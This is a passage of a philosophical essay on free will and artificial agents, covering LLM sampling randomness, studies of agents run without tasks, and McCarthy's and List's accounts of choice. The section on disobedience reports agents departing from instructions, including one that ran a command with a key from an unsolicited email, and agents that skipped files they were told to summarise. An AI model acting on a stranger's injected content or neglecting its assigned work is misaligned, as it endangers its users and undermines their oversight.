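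However, a history is not always enough. One agent may have link strengths of 11 and 1 because only one move earned a reward. Another may have the same strengths even though both moves earned the same reward, because it happened to choose one of them ten times in a row. Both acquired their habits through their own behaviour, but only the first agent's habit reflects a difference between the moves. If the first has a better claim to its action, it must be because its links have adjusted to what works. Räz likewise holds that an agent must acquire control by learning, and that depending on the past is necessary for learning but not sufficient for control.

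Briegel and Müller's third point is that real agents constantly interact with their surroundings, so it is unclear what would count as a replay. For instance, a cosmic ray might strike the agent in one replay and change its memory. They do not want to rely on this point alone, and it doesn't help much, because the ray would be another chance event, unrelated to what the agent had learned.

None of the three points depends on true chance. The agent learns by the same rules whatever the source of its random numbers, and Briegel and Müller accept that an agent with pseudo-random numbers would behave similarly in most situations. They answer that the rule behind such numbers would have only an accidental connection to the agent's development, while the random walk is essential to it. But nobody would explain the agent's preference for moving left by citing the decay of an atom, any more than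 by citing a seed.

This matters less for Müller and Briegel's aim in 2018, which was only to show that free agency can exist in an undetermined world. They leave open whether a deterministic substitute for chance would do as well. Their agent is a reasonable example of how to combine learning and chance without making behaviour erratic. The later claim that indeterminism is a key resource for agency is harder to support with the agent's performance, because the door game shows that an agent benefits from varying its behaviour, but not that the variation has to be undetermined.

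Briegel and Müller have another reason for wanting true chance. They believe that in a deterministic world, events long before an agent existed would already have settled everything it does, so nothing could be its own doing. If they are right, agency requires indeterminism, even if indeterminism adds little to control. But the agent provides no evidence for this, because it would learn to guard the doors whether or not the world was deterministic.

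*The Disutility of Indeterminism* makes a similar criticism of Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell, who also defend libertarian free will against the objection from luck. It argues that they have not shown that an open future makes agents more responsible, because on their own account an agent gains control only by constraining the chance events inside it. Briegel's agent gains control the same way. Ten rewards reduce the randomness of its move from 1 bit to 0.41 bits, and a second attempt reduces it to about 0.06 bits.

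Briegel and De las Cuevas describe a quantum version of such an agent, in which the walk passes through combinations of fragments at once. This might make the agent more efficient, but Briegel says the quantum version is not essential to his argument about freedom.

If the trained agent's moves are its own because of what it has learned, they are its own whether its random numbers come from Turing's roulette wheel or from the digits of π.

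## Language models: sampled answers and agents run without a task

Language models also rely on random numbers, so a model may give different answers when asked the same question twice. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents built on these models as less deterministic and less predictable, and in this respect more like humans than computers. Whether they also have some of the freedom humans have depends on what makes their behaviour vary.

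### From a prompt to the next word

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed list of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands long. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe a loop that repeats for every token:

1. The model computes a score for each token on its list, using all the text so far.
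2. A formula turns the scores into probabilities.
3. The program picks one token, usually by a random draw.
4. It adds this token to the text and starts again.

The formula gives token i the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the token's score and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less spread out. Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the", and only three words can follow: "sofa" with a score of 2, "roof" with 1 and "piano" with 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives the probabilities in the middle row of the table.

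| Temperature | "sofa" | "roof" | "piano" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.64 bits |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.20 bits |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.47 bits |

To choose a word, the program gives each candidate a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 equal in length to its probability. It then generates a number between 0 and 1 and chooses the word whose stretch contains that number. At a temperature of 1, "sofa" has the stretch from 0 to 0.67 and "roof" has the stretch from 0.67 to 0.91, so 0.70 gives "roof". At a temperature of 0.5, the same number gives "sofa" because the stretch for "sofa" extends past 0.70.

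A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so programs usually take the highest-scoring token every time instead. At very high temperatures, the three words become almost equally likely and the entropy approaches 1.58 bits. Some programs also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. If only "sofa" and "roof" remain at a temperature of 1, their probabilities rise to 0.73 and 0.27, and the entropy falls to 0.84 bits.

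### Turning up the temperature

A higher temperature makes the answer depend less on the prompt, but it is hard to see why that would make the model freer. The scores reflect what the model has learned about which words fit the text, and the temperature changes only how closely the draw follows them. At an extremely high temperature, a model would write gibberish whatever the prompt was, and this would be its freest output if freedom grew with the number of bits that the input leaves undetermined.

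The user or the company running the model normally sets its temperature. A developer could let the model raise its own temperature when it ran out of ideas, which would be the kind of controlled randomness Hills describes. But then the case for freedom would rest on the model's judgement about when to raise it, not on the added randomness.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) objects to deterministic operation and treats variability as vital to artificial cognition. This view has some merit, since Hydari and Iqbal note that a model that always picks the most likely token can become repetitive. They also mention applications that generate several answers and then rank or check them. These applications resemble two-stage models of free will, and control is more likely to be found in their ranking step than in their random draws.

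Random draws matter more when the model can act. In an invented example by Hydari and Iqbal, a customer-support agent chooses among four next steps. At a temperature of 1, it has a 64 percent chance of looking up the order, a 20 percent chance of passing the case to a human, a 14 percent chance of asking for clarification and a 2 percent chance of refusing the request. Each step affects what the agent learns next, so one draw can change the rest of the conversation. A customer whose request was refused could reasonably call it bad luck, and philosophers likewise object that undetermined choices in people are a matter of luck.

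### Three reasons for a different answer

The draw is usually pseudo-random. Hydari and Iqbal provide a program that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, and gives both the same seed. At a temperature of 0.8, the two copies should write the same text, token for token. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), users of SGLang, its software for running large models, can now also set a seed for each request and get repeatable answers at temperatures above 0. Like Turing's machine driven by the digits of π, a model with a fixed seed uses a fixed sequence of numbers that only looks random.

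Answers can also differ because the model receives more text than the user typed. A chatbot or agent may add hidden instructions, notes from earlier conversations, search results and a list of available tools. If any of these change, the same question is part of a different input, and even a fully deterministic model could answer it differently.

Many models also give different answers to the same prompt at a temperature of 0, when no words are chosen at random. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued that the main cause is variation in how many other people are using the server. It argued that a common earlier explanation, that graphics chips do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong.

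The effect starts with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. So the order of addition can change the result. A server processes requests from different users in batches, and the batch size often affects the order in which it adds numbers. The scores then change slightly, and if two tokens are nearly tied, the one that scored lower may now score higher.

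Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

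The choice between Queens and New York City has an entropy of only about 0.07 bits, but small differences accumulated over the rest of the text. The entropy of the full answers must have been between 3.7 and 6.3 bits, given the number of distinct answers and how often the most common one appeared. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the same kind of growth in reasoning models, where a minor early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought. The unstable circuits that Maye and colleagues proposed for the fly's brain would amplify small disturbances similarly.

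Newer work has found further causes of this variation and measured how much the remedy slows servers. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that even when each request was sent alone, so that no other users could affect it, answers still diverged if the server reused stored calculations for text it had already processed. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that these effects are shifts in the probabilities, so they may matter at higher temperatures too. In the example of the cat, a number of 0.665 lies almost on the boundary between "sofa" and "roof", and a tiny shift could change the word even with the same seed. *CoRun* (2026) reports that the standard remedy can reduce the amount of text a server produces by up to 74 percent, and proposes an alternative that reduces it less. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a repeatable answer slowed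 down all the others in its batch, and output fell by 56 percent. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to leave some of this variation in, even though it makes debugging harder, as it did on the Ferranti Mark I.

This variation doesn't require the server as a whole to behave randomly. Thinking Machines Lab says that the server does the same thing again if it gets exactly the same set of requests. A single user can't see or control the other requests, so the variation counts as chance for them, though someone who could see the whole server would count those requests as input. Either way, it would be odd to say that a model freely chose to mention Queens when that depended on how busy the server was.

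### Eighteen runs without a task

These explanations cover small departures from a likely answer. It is less obvious what determines a model's behaviour when the prompt contains no particular request. Szeider (2025) investigated this in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, using six models from four companies. Each agent's prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want."

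Each run lasted ten cycles. When the model finished a response, the program immediately restarted it with the full record of what it had written. The agent could store memories in a database and send messages to a human operator, who replied only when the agent wrote first. It could not run code or affect anything outside the experiment. Szeider ran every model three times and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In "systematic production" the agent chose a project and worked through it. In "methodological self-inquiry" it designed experiments on itself, and in "recursive conceptualization" it philosophised about its own nature.

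| Model | Temperature | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| O3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One O3 agent began with ant colonies and proposed a "negative pheromone" that would steer simulated ants away from bad routes. It worked out the mathematics, wrote a program and finally checked its code for mistakes. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator. It read its own notes first instead, then recorded the failed prediction as an exciting discovery. No agent asked for more abilities or tried to continue after the experiment ended.

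The models differed more than chance would predict. The uncertainty about a run's pattern is 1.54 bits, and knowing which model produced the run reduces it to 0.57 bits on average. Part of this reduction comes from having only three runs per model, since randomly shuffling the labels would already reduce the uncertainty to about 1.0 bit. But shuffling would give three or more models the same pattern in all their runs only about 1 percent of the time. The labels are one researcher's reading of long transcripts, and Szeider says that the Grok agent he classified under projects had philosophical undertones.

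Sampling explains little of the difference between models. All the temperatures were low, and Grok's results varied the most even though its temperature was 0, while Opus philosophised every time at 0.2. Small numerical effects may have made the Grok runs diverge, and so may the operator's replies, which were part of the input. These replies sometimes had a large influence, as when the operator mentioned being mortal and an Opus agent then concluded that finitude creates meaning.

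That agent also wrote about free will. Referring to chaos theory, it suggested that "we feel free because we're too complex to predict ourselves". The idea is respectable, but the sentence is weak evidence that the agent felt anything. *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2026) describes a later experiment in which four models rated how unpleasant they found an impossible task. Using a tool described as restoring their equilibrium, which actually did nothing, lowered the ratings by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale. A similar tool with a neutral description had little effect. The experiment cannot show whether the description changed a state that the models were reporting or whether they just wrote text that suited the description. A model's remarks about feeling free have the same problem.

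### What filled the gap

Szeider thinks the patterns most plausibly come from the agents' training on human writing. The consistency of GPT-5, O3 and Opus supports this explanation. So does an informal test described in *AI Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, in which Changkun, a software engineer, repeatedly gave agents a clean computer and no goal. He expected random results, but Anthropic's Claude always built the Game of Life, a well-known simulation, and OpenAI's Codex always built a to-do app.

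If training filled the gap, that does not by itself mean the agents lacked freedom. Someone with an unexpected day off usually falls back on habits and interests acquired from other people, and a friend might guess what they will do. This doesn't make us think the person is unfree, as long as they are doing something they care about. Admittedly, a model's training is its maker's choice in a way that a person's upbringing is not. But the more immediate question is whether GPT-5 builds projects because it has a lasting aim or because a project plan is likely to follow a prompt of this kind. If it has a lasting aim, it should still pursue that aim when the prompt changes.

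Szeider's prompt described the agent as designed for "continuous exploration", said it "must proactively choose what to explore", and called its final response in each cycle a private note to itself. An agent that explored its own nature in private notes was therefore doing more or less what the prompt suggested. The program also restarted the model after every response, so the agent could hardly do nothing.

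In a larger experiment, reported in *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models one of three open instructions: "Do what you want", "Explore the environment and decide what to do" or "You have no assigned task". Some runs took place in a nearly empty folder, others in folders that imitated a public-service workplace, such as a hospital planning its staffing. An agent could end its run at any time. The comparison between the two settings covers at most the first 50 turns of each run.

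Most of the agents did little. They read the records in 97 percent of the 1,800 runs with workplace files, but produced a document or gave themselves a task in only 19 percent. In the nearly empty folder, they did so in 16 percent of runs. About a third of the agents in the workplace runs wrote that they needed an instruction, although they had no way to ask for one. One run of Mistral-Small-2603 repeated the same actions for 50 turns and finished by rereading the file it had started with.

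The results again varied more between models than between instructions. Gemma-3-12B never produced anything, while Apertus-8B produced something in 90 percent of the workplace runs, although much of it was boilerplate. But Claude Sonnet 4 behaved very differently in the two experiments. In Szeider's, it wrote about 83,000 characters per run, mostly about itself. In the workplace runs, it typically read each file once, wrote a single summary and stopped, and in about half of the runs it wrote no file. The experiments differed in several ways, including the temperature, so this difference cannot be attributed to the wording alone. Still, Sonnet 4 does not seem to have a lasting interest in its own nature that it pursues whenever it is free to.

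### Agents on newer models

Only one of the ten models in that experiment came out in 2026. The closest thing to a test of Szeider's findings on newer models is *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), which also changed the set-up a great deal. It ran six agents for about twelve weeks on models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The agents had internet access, long-term memory and a limited budget, but no assigned tasks. They published essays, composed music and made websites, and one sold a book of its essays to a stranger for five dollars.

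At first, the agents mostly reacted to messages. Their software's default prompt called each agent a personal assistant with "no independent goals". In late April, the researchers removed this, described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world" and made other changes. Spontaneous activity then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues admit that they cannot separate the agents' own development from the effect of the new wording. They also counted any message as spontaneous if nobody else had written in the previous 15 minutes, even though a timer woke the agents at regular intervals.

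In other systems, the designers more openly specify what the agent does when no user has given it a task. The agent in *GenericAgent* (2026) starts working by itself once its user has been away for 30 minutes, but it picks its tasks from built-in routines and within a preset policy.

The agents' own notes are the most interesting candidate. In *OpenLife*, each agent could rewrite the files that described who it was and how it should act, and it received these files as input each time it was activated. The agents' undirected writing became more distinct by one measure, which rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May. Two of the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, yet one mainly wrote essays while the other composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Their training was identical, so their memories, notes and encounters probably explain much of the difference, unless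 their starting files already differed. Learning had a similar effect on genetically identical flies.

Whether an agent's saved notes are input depends on what we count as the agent. They are input to the language model alone, which keeps nothing from one call to the next, but they are internal state of the whole system of model, files and program. Counting the whole system as the agent seems better when it runs for weeks, just as we count a person's memories as part of the person. The agent's past behaviour then helps determine what it does next.

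Unlike the toggling lamp, an agent that keeps notes can store a plan. The O3 agent that took up ant colonies kept to the subject for ten cycles and judged its own code by what it was trying to build. A compatibilist could see the beginnings of control in this, because the agent had a goal that affected what it did, and it changed its approach when something did not work. It may have chosen ants almost arbitrarily, but many people choose their hobbies that way too.

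The evidence is still limited. An agent that has just read its plan will tend to continue it simply because language models continue text, and ten cycles are too few to show whether it would keep to the plan despite distractions or drop it for a good reason. Masumori and colleagues found that their agents were much worse at finding problems worth solving than at solving problems they were given.

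### Disobeying an instruction

Disobedience may look like better evidence of independence, because an agent that ignores an order may seem to have a will of its own. AI agents departed from their instructions in several incidents in 2026. *Agents of Chaos*, a study carried out that February, says that the harmful behaviour it observed raises unresolved questions about accountability and delegated authority.

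An instruction is only one of an agent's inputs. The agent may also read emails, websites, error messages and its own notes, and any of these can outweigh what its user told it. One of the *OpenLife* agents accepted a password-like key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who the sender was. If its owner had forbidden this, the agent would have disobeyed the owner by following a stranger's suggestion. No one could have predicted this from the instruction alone, but someone who also knew about the email might have.

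Training can have the same effect, and it can also lead to disobedience that is clearly not a sign of independence. Kozachek and Srivastava gave some agents the explicit task of summarising the files in a folder. Most of them wrote something, but in half of the runs they did not open the records they were supposed to summarise, and there is no sign that they were pursuing another goal instead.

Showing that an agent acted independently would require varying the other inputs too. If the agent refused an order regardless of the order's wording, the other text it had read and the random seed, but stopped refusing when its reason no longer applied, then something stable in the agent would explain its behaviour. The same test could support the independence of an agent that obeyed for a reason, as Vermeersch's mathematical schoolgirl did.

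## A chess program with no chance in it

A simple chess program always makes the same move in the same position if it has no random element and stores nothing from earlier moves. This makes it different from the flies, people and language models discussed so far, which can all respond differently to the same input. In the entropy equation, the program's behaviour has 0 bits of entropy given the position, so the argument for free will does not apply to it.

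John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought that even a chess program with no chance in it has a little free will. If he was right, an agent can be free without having what the argument's first premise describes.

### Listing the moves and choosing one

A typical chess program, as McCarthy (2000) describes it, lists the moves available in a position, tries each one to get a score, and makes the highest-scoring move. He credits the program with a little free will because it considers alternatives. In his view, a car has none and a human being has a lot.

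McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides the process into two parts. The first part works out which actions are available and what would follow from each. It uses what he calls a non-deterministic theory, because the theory gives the result of every action without saying which action will happen. The second part picks the action with the best result. For two actions, a₁ and a₂, in a situation s, the rule is

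Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and otherwise a₂

where Result(a, s) is the situation that follows from doing a in s. McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who would have 2 million dollars after one action and 1 million after the other. The list of results leaves open what John will do. Once we add that he prefers more money to less, it follows that he takes the 2 million.

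The table shows an invented chess position in which the program evaluates three moves, each with two possible replies. The scores are the program's advantage in pawns, counting a bishop or knight as 3 and a queen as 9. The program gives each move the lower of its two scores, on the assumption that the opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the program.

| Move | After one reply | After the other reply | Score |
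|---|---|---|---|
| Take a bishop with the queen | −6 | +3 | −6 |
| Take a pawn with the knight | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Castle | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |

The program takes the pawn, and will do so whenever this position comes up. But it could have castled in more than one sense. The rules allowed it, and the program would have castled if the pawn had been defended, because giving up a knight for a pawn would have scored −2. It could not have castled in the same position with the same scores and the same rule for choosing.

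McCarthy prefers a sense of "can" that depends on the program's place in the world. To find out what one part of a system can do, he imagines cutting the lines that carry its output and feeding in other signals instead. The part can do whatever some sequence of those signals would bring about. If the chess program had sent the signal for castling, the king and rook would have moved, so the program can castle, even though it won't. He argues that a program should use this sense while deciding, because it has not yet worked out what it will do. To choose a move, the program has to compare it with others that it won't make.

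What a person can do depends on where we make the cut. If we cut at the joints, a man can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we cut at the nerves that lead to his muscles, he cannot do that, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned how. If we cut further in, between his will and his knowledge, he cannot dial a secret telephone number because he does not know it. McCarthy warns against narrowing the sense of "can" until people can do only what they actually do, because the word would then be superfluous. He also thinks that ordinary complaints about freedom are about choices in his sense. East Germany, for example, denied its citizens choices, but not the freedom that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

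### A table that plays the same moves

A program can also play without comparing moves. Tic-tac-toe has so few positions that a programmer could store the right move for each one in a table, and the program would look up its move there. McCarthy says such a program would not have free will, even if it always made the same moves as a program that compares them. Ken Thompson built chess programs of this kind for endings with five or fewer pieces. When McCarthy was writing, all programs for the full game of chess looked ahead, because a table of every position was not feasible.

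For both kinds of program, the position leaves 0 bits open and the internal state adds nothing, so the entropy equation gives the same result. The programs differ in how they respond when someone changes the piece values. Suppose the owner of each program sets a bishop's value to 12 pawns. The program that compares moves now calculates a gain of at least 3 pawns from giving up its queen for the bishop, so it takes the bishop. The program with a table still takes the pawn, because someone compared the moves when making the table and the program only looks up the result during the game.

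A compatibilist who cares about control therefore has a reason to treat the two programs differently. But McCarthy also says that practice often replaces deliberate choice with an immediate response, and that such a response does not involve free will. His condition then has the awkward consequence that a chess master who sees the right move at once exercises less free will than a beginner who has to work it out. It seems better to call the master free as long as she would notice, and reconsider, if the usual move stopped serving her purpose.

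McCarthy also denied free will to almost all animals, because he thought they react without comparing consequences. A frog that catches a fly does not weigh this against leaving the fly alone. He did not count a blink as free either, though he would count a decision to go through thorny bushes if the animal weighed the danger to its eyes. He accepted that experiments might prove him wrong about some animals, and proposed one for apes. An ape pushes a lever left or right to knock a prize off a shelf. The prize then bounces off six baffles, which an experimenter has set at random, and lands in front of either this ape or a rival. The baffles have 2⁶ = 64 possible settings. If the ape learned with 32 of them and then succeeded with the other 32 without further practice, McCarthy would conclude that it could predict the bounces. The experimenter would have to rule out shortcuts, such as looking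 only at the last baffle.

McCarthy's account deliberately leaves out praise and blame, and does not require the agent to know that it has choices. It gives a clear sense in which a deterministic agent chooses, but in that sense the agent could have made a rejected move only if something had been different.

### Possibility at different levels of description

In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2011) argues that a person in a deterministic world can have more than one action open to them, even with the circumstances held fixed. List thinks it is not enough that they would have acted differently in other circumstances. For example, an obsession might prevent someone from ever trying to do anything but one thing. It may be true that they would succeed at something else if they tried, but we would not say that they are able to do it.

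His argument depends on describing the same world at different levels of detail. Suppose that the world, described in full detail, can be in state a1 or state a2. State a1 always leads to B and a2 always leads to C, so each state has only one possible future. A psychologist's less detailed description counts both a1 and a2 as state A, and at that level A sometimes leads to B and sometimes to C. If a1 and a2 are equally likely, someone who knows only that the world is in state A needs one more bit of information to predict what happens next, while someone who knows the detailed state needs none.

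List defines possibility separately for each level. An event is possible at a given time if it happens in at least one permitted history that matches the actual history up to that time, when both are described at that level. So if the detailed state is a1, only B is physically possible, but both B and C are possible at the level of A. For example, A might be the state of a woman deciding between tea and coffee, and a1 and a2 might be two of the many arrangements of particles that could make her up at that moment. List uses the term "agential possibility" for what is possible for her when she is described as a person with beliefs and desires.

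He thinks this is also what people normally mean by "can". The linguist Angelika Kratzer tells a story about a judge who wonders whether a murderer could have acted otherwise. A philosopher, Professor Schielrecht, objects that the question makes no sense, because given the whole situation the man could only have done what he did. Kratzer replies that the judge was asking only about certain aspects of the situation. List agrees and suggests that the relevant aspects are the man's capacities as an agent.

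It is less clear that this helps the chess program. In the invented position, the board, the program's values and its rule for choosing already determine a single move. Other moves become possible only if we leave the values out of the description, but then we can no longer explain the choice. The program is therefore deterministic at the level of its goals as well as its circuits. List says that determinism of this kind in human psychology would undermine free will, though he sees little reason to expect it.

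In his later paper on AI, List does not attribute free will to a chess computer, for a related reason. We can describe the computer as moving from one board position to the next by a fixed rule, without mentioning choice. He thinks this description explains the computer as well as one that mentions choice, and that no similar description is available for people. He and McCarthy are both compatibilists, but they disagree about this program because List requires alternatives that remain open at the level of goals. McCarthy's program has none, and it's hard to see why it would be freer if it sometimes made a move it had scored lower.

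### Missing detail, weather and dice

One could object that state A is open only because its description leaves something out. McCarthy gives an example of this, though he did not intend it as an objection to List. Superhuman Martians could work out a chess program's next move from its electronics. Someone with less computing power could predict the move by running the program on another machine. A human opponent may know only that the program will avoid certain disastrous moves, and not which of two others it will choose. Both moves are possible for her only because she does not know enough.

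List answers that the psychological description is more than a rough approximation of the physical one. He argues that we should accept what our best theories in each field assume, and the best theories of human behaviour assume that people have options. Economists, for instance, find that adding an option can change what people do even if nobody chooses it. List (2023) adds in *Agential possibilities* that a system can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another, so it would be a mistake to regard only the detailed description as correct.

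This reply answers the objection that higher-level possibilities just reflect ignorance. List can say that the chess player really is ignorant, because her model is not the best explanation of the program, while the psychologist's model of a person may be the best one available. But the best explanation can depend on who needs it, and the Martians might not need psychology. List holds that psychological facts would not disappear just because someone could explain them physically, but he accepts that free will would be in doubt if physics made psychological descriptions unnecessary.

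A weather description such as "warm and humid with falling pressure" leaves open whether it will rain, even if the position and speed of every molecule determine the answer. Similarly, "she threw the die" leaves all six faces possible. List accepts that, in any system, a higher-level description can leave open what a lower-level one determines, so openness at a higher level cannot be what makes an agent free.

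List answers that agency requires forks "amongst which we can choose", whereas a random process merely has several possible outcomes. We do not explain processes such as rain by attributing wants to them. List also mentions a stricter definition of ability, which David Storrs-Fox suggested to him. Under this definition, an agent can do something only if it is possible at the level of agency and the agent would succeed if they tried. A player may be about to roll a six, but she would usually fail if she tried to roll one, so she does not have the ability to do it.

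This answer excludes weather and dice by adding goals and control as requirements, but openness does not help distinguish the player's choices from the die's results. The chess program already meets the second half of the stricter definition in a simple form, since nothing would stop it from castling if it rated castling the best move. List notes that critics might accuse his view of basing free will on randomness, as they accuse libertarians who rely on quantum events.

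### Fisher's objection

Long before List's work, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and the philosopher Aaron Sloman independently suggested that AI could help reconcile free action with science. They expected that as computers became better at planning and acting with a purpose, it would become clearer how free action is possible. Boden knew that many people fear the opposite, and in *Autonomy & Artificiality* she describes the worry that AI is even worse for our self-respect than behaviourism, which at least compared us with living things such as rats.

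Fisher replied to Boden and Sloman in *A note on free will and artificial intelligence* (1983). He accepted that computers might do much of what they expected, but denied that this would make free will compatible with determinism. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Fisher's Argument*, a summary for students, sets out his reasoning:

1. If a machine can act freely, so can a human being.
2. If determinism is true, no human being can act freely.
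3. Determinism is true.
4. So no machine can act freely.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and none of them is about what a program can do, so Fisher could admit that a chess program compares moves and still deny that it is free. He seems to be right about this, because the program shows only that a deterministic process can compare options, and an incompatibilist does not need to dispute that.

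The argument then depends on the second and third premises. Fisher thought that any true explanation of an action relies on causal laws, that these laws are deterministic, and that under them the agent could not have done otherwise in any sense. The claim that the laws are deterministic is doubtful if radioactive decay happens by chance. But replacing the third premise with one that allows chance would do little to show that the chess program has free will, and McCarthy agrees with those who say that it makes no difference to free will whether a system is probabilistic or quantum mechanical.

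List's distinction between levels applies to the second premise. Fisher infers from a single physically possible future that the agent has a single possible action. This inference needs the further assumption that what is physically impossible is also impossible at the level of agency, which is false in the example with states a1 and a2. Fisher's conclusion therefore does not follow from the definition of determinism alone.

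An incompatibilist can answer that List has changed the subject. If the world is in state a1, C could happen only if the world had been in a2 instead, which would require a past that differed in some detail. According to *No easy compatibilism*, compatibilists usually defend the ability to do otherwise by denying that the past is fixed or that the laws are, and many philosophers find either denial unacceptable. List holds the past fixed only as a psychologist would describe it, but a libertarian wants it fixed in every detail. Peck, in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*, similarly argues that List still relies on the hypothetical kind of possibility he wanted to avoid.

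Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, accepts that a deterministic lower level can support an indeterministic higher one. He objects that the theories List relies on, such as decision theory, explain what people do but not whether anyone deserves blame. To explain a theft, we may need to assume that the thief had options, without knowing whether he had the kind of control that would make it fair to punish him. This criticism seems correct, though it is less damaging if, as List says, free will is only one requirement for responsibility.

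Others dispute the link between the levels. In *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, Galeazzi and Rendsvig find List's model formally consistent but philosophically inadequate. Gebharter (2019) goes further in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, with a probabilistic model in which physical determinism does make it impossible for an agent to do otherwise. He says the model uses only assumptions that List is committed to. If he is right, List's reply to Fisher also fails.

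### Whether a free agent must be independent of its input

A compatibilist can accept that an agent is free even if anyone who knows its make-up could work out its action from its input. The chess program is too simple to prove this, since many compatibilists would deny that it has real goals. But they would then be denying it freedom because it lacks real goals, and making its moves depend less on the position would not give it any.

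Most compatibilists do need a weaker kind of independence. Suppose the program's king is in check and there is only one legal move. Every program that follows the rules will make that move, so the program's values make no difference. In the position with three moves, a program that valued bishops more highly would have acted differently. An agent's goals can make a difference only if some agents with other goals would respond differently to the same input. For this reason, the second of the four claims, that the whole history of input does not fix the behaviour, is true of the chess program, though the third is false. Philosophers who agree with Frankfurt might not require even this weaker independence, because someone can act for their own reasons even when only one action is available.

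Libertarians hold that a choice is free only if the whole earlier state of the world, including the input, leaves it open. A free choice therefore can't be fully determined by input, and the chess program fails the libertarian requirement because nothing in it is left to chance. Adding radium, which decays randomly, would satisfy the requirement, but it is not obvious which of the program's choices the decay should affect. If it only breaks ties, the program's move is undetermined only when the best moves have equal scores. If it can overrule the scores, the program will sometimes make a move that it scored lower than another.

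Kane asks for less, because he requires only that some of the choices that formed a person's character were undetermined. An agent could then act freely even when its input and internal state fully determine its action. Someone could train Briegel's door-guarding agent with true random numbers, then switch them off and make it always follow its strongest link. It would then be as deterministic as the chess program, but the choices that formed its habits would have been undetermined. Both would lack the reasons and effort that Kane also requires, and the chess program would also lack the undetermined past.

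## Voyager and an imagined drone judged by three conditions

We can explain a chess program's moves without saying that it chooses, which is one reason why List does not count it as free. This is harder with a program that sets itself tasks and writes new code to carry them out. In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) uses List's standard to argue that one such program, Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, has a form of free will, and that an imagined assassin drone does too.

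### The three conditions and the test

According to List, something has free will if and only if it has intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. Most philosophers accept the last two requirements in some form. Intentional agency means acting toward goals, based on states such as beliefs and desires.

A belief here is any representation of how things are, and a desire is a representation of how they should be or a ranking of outcomes. Neither has to involve feeling. List wants the conditions to fit distinctions that judges already make. For example, a competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three conditions, but a sleepwalker who injures someone does not.

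He defines control by two statements about what would have happened otherwise. An intention is the difference-making cause of an action if both are true:

1. Without the intention, the agent would not have performed the action.
2. With the intention, in other similar circumstances, the agent would also have performed it.

Suppose a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. Without that intention, she would have kept her arm down, and with it, she would have raised her arm even if she had sat in another chair. But she would probably still have raised her arm if a few of her neurons had fired slightly differently. List therefore thinks that her intention explains the action better than the detailed state of her brain does.

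To find out whether a system meets the conditions, List adapts Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires and seeing how well this predicts and explains its behaviour. List asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to view the system as an agent with alternatives and control. In the first version of his paper, from 2024, he set the stricter requirement that this view be "explanatorily indispensable". The change matters for AI because engineers may one day find another way to explain behaviour that we now seem able to explain only in terms of goals. The system would then fail the stricter test but might still pass the later one.

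The test makes alternative possibilities fairly easy to establish, because anyone who accepts an explanation in terms of goals already assumes that the agent evaluated several options and picked one on that basis. This seems too easy, since we also explain compulsive behaviour by what a person wants. We may say that someone washes his hands for the tenth time because he wants to get rid of germs, and still doubt that he could have stopped. List himself says that people who act out of compulsion do not meet the conditions, so an explanation in terms of goals can't always be enough.

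### Why List asks for neither chance nor surprise

List requires alternatives only at the level where we describe a system as an agent, so on his view it does not matter whether the underlying algorithm contains a random step.

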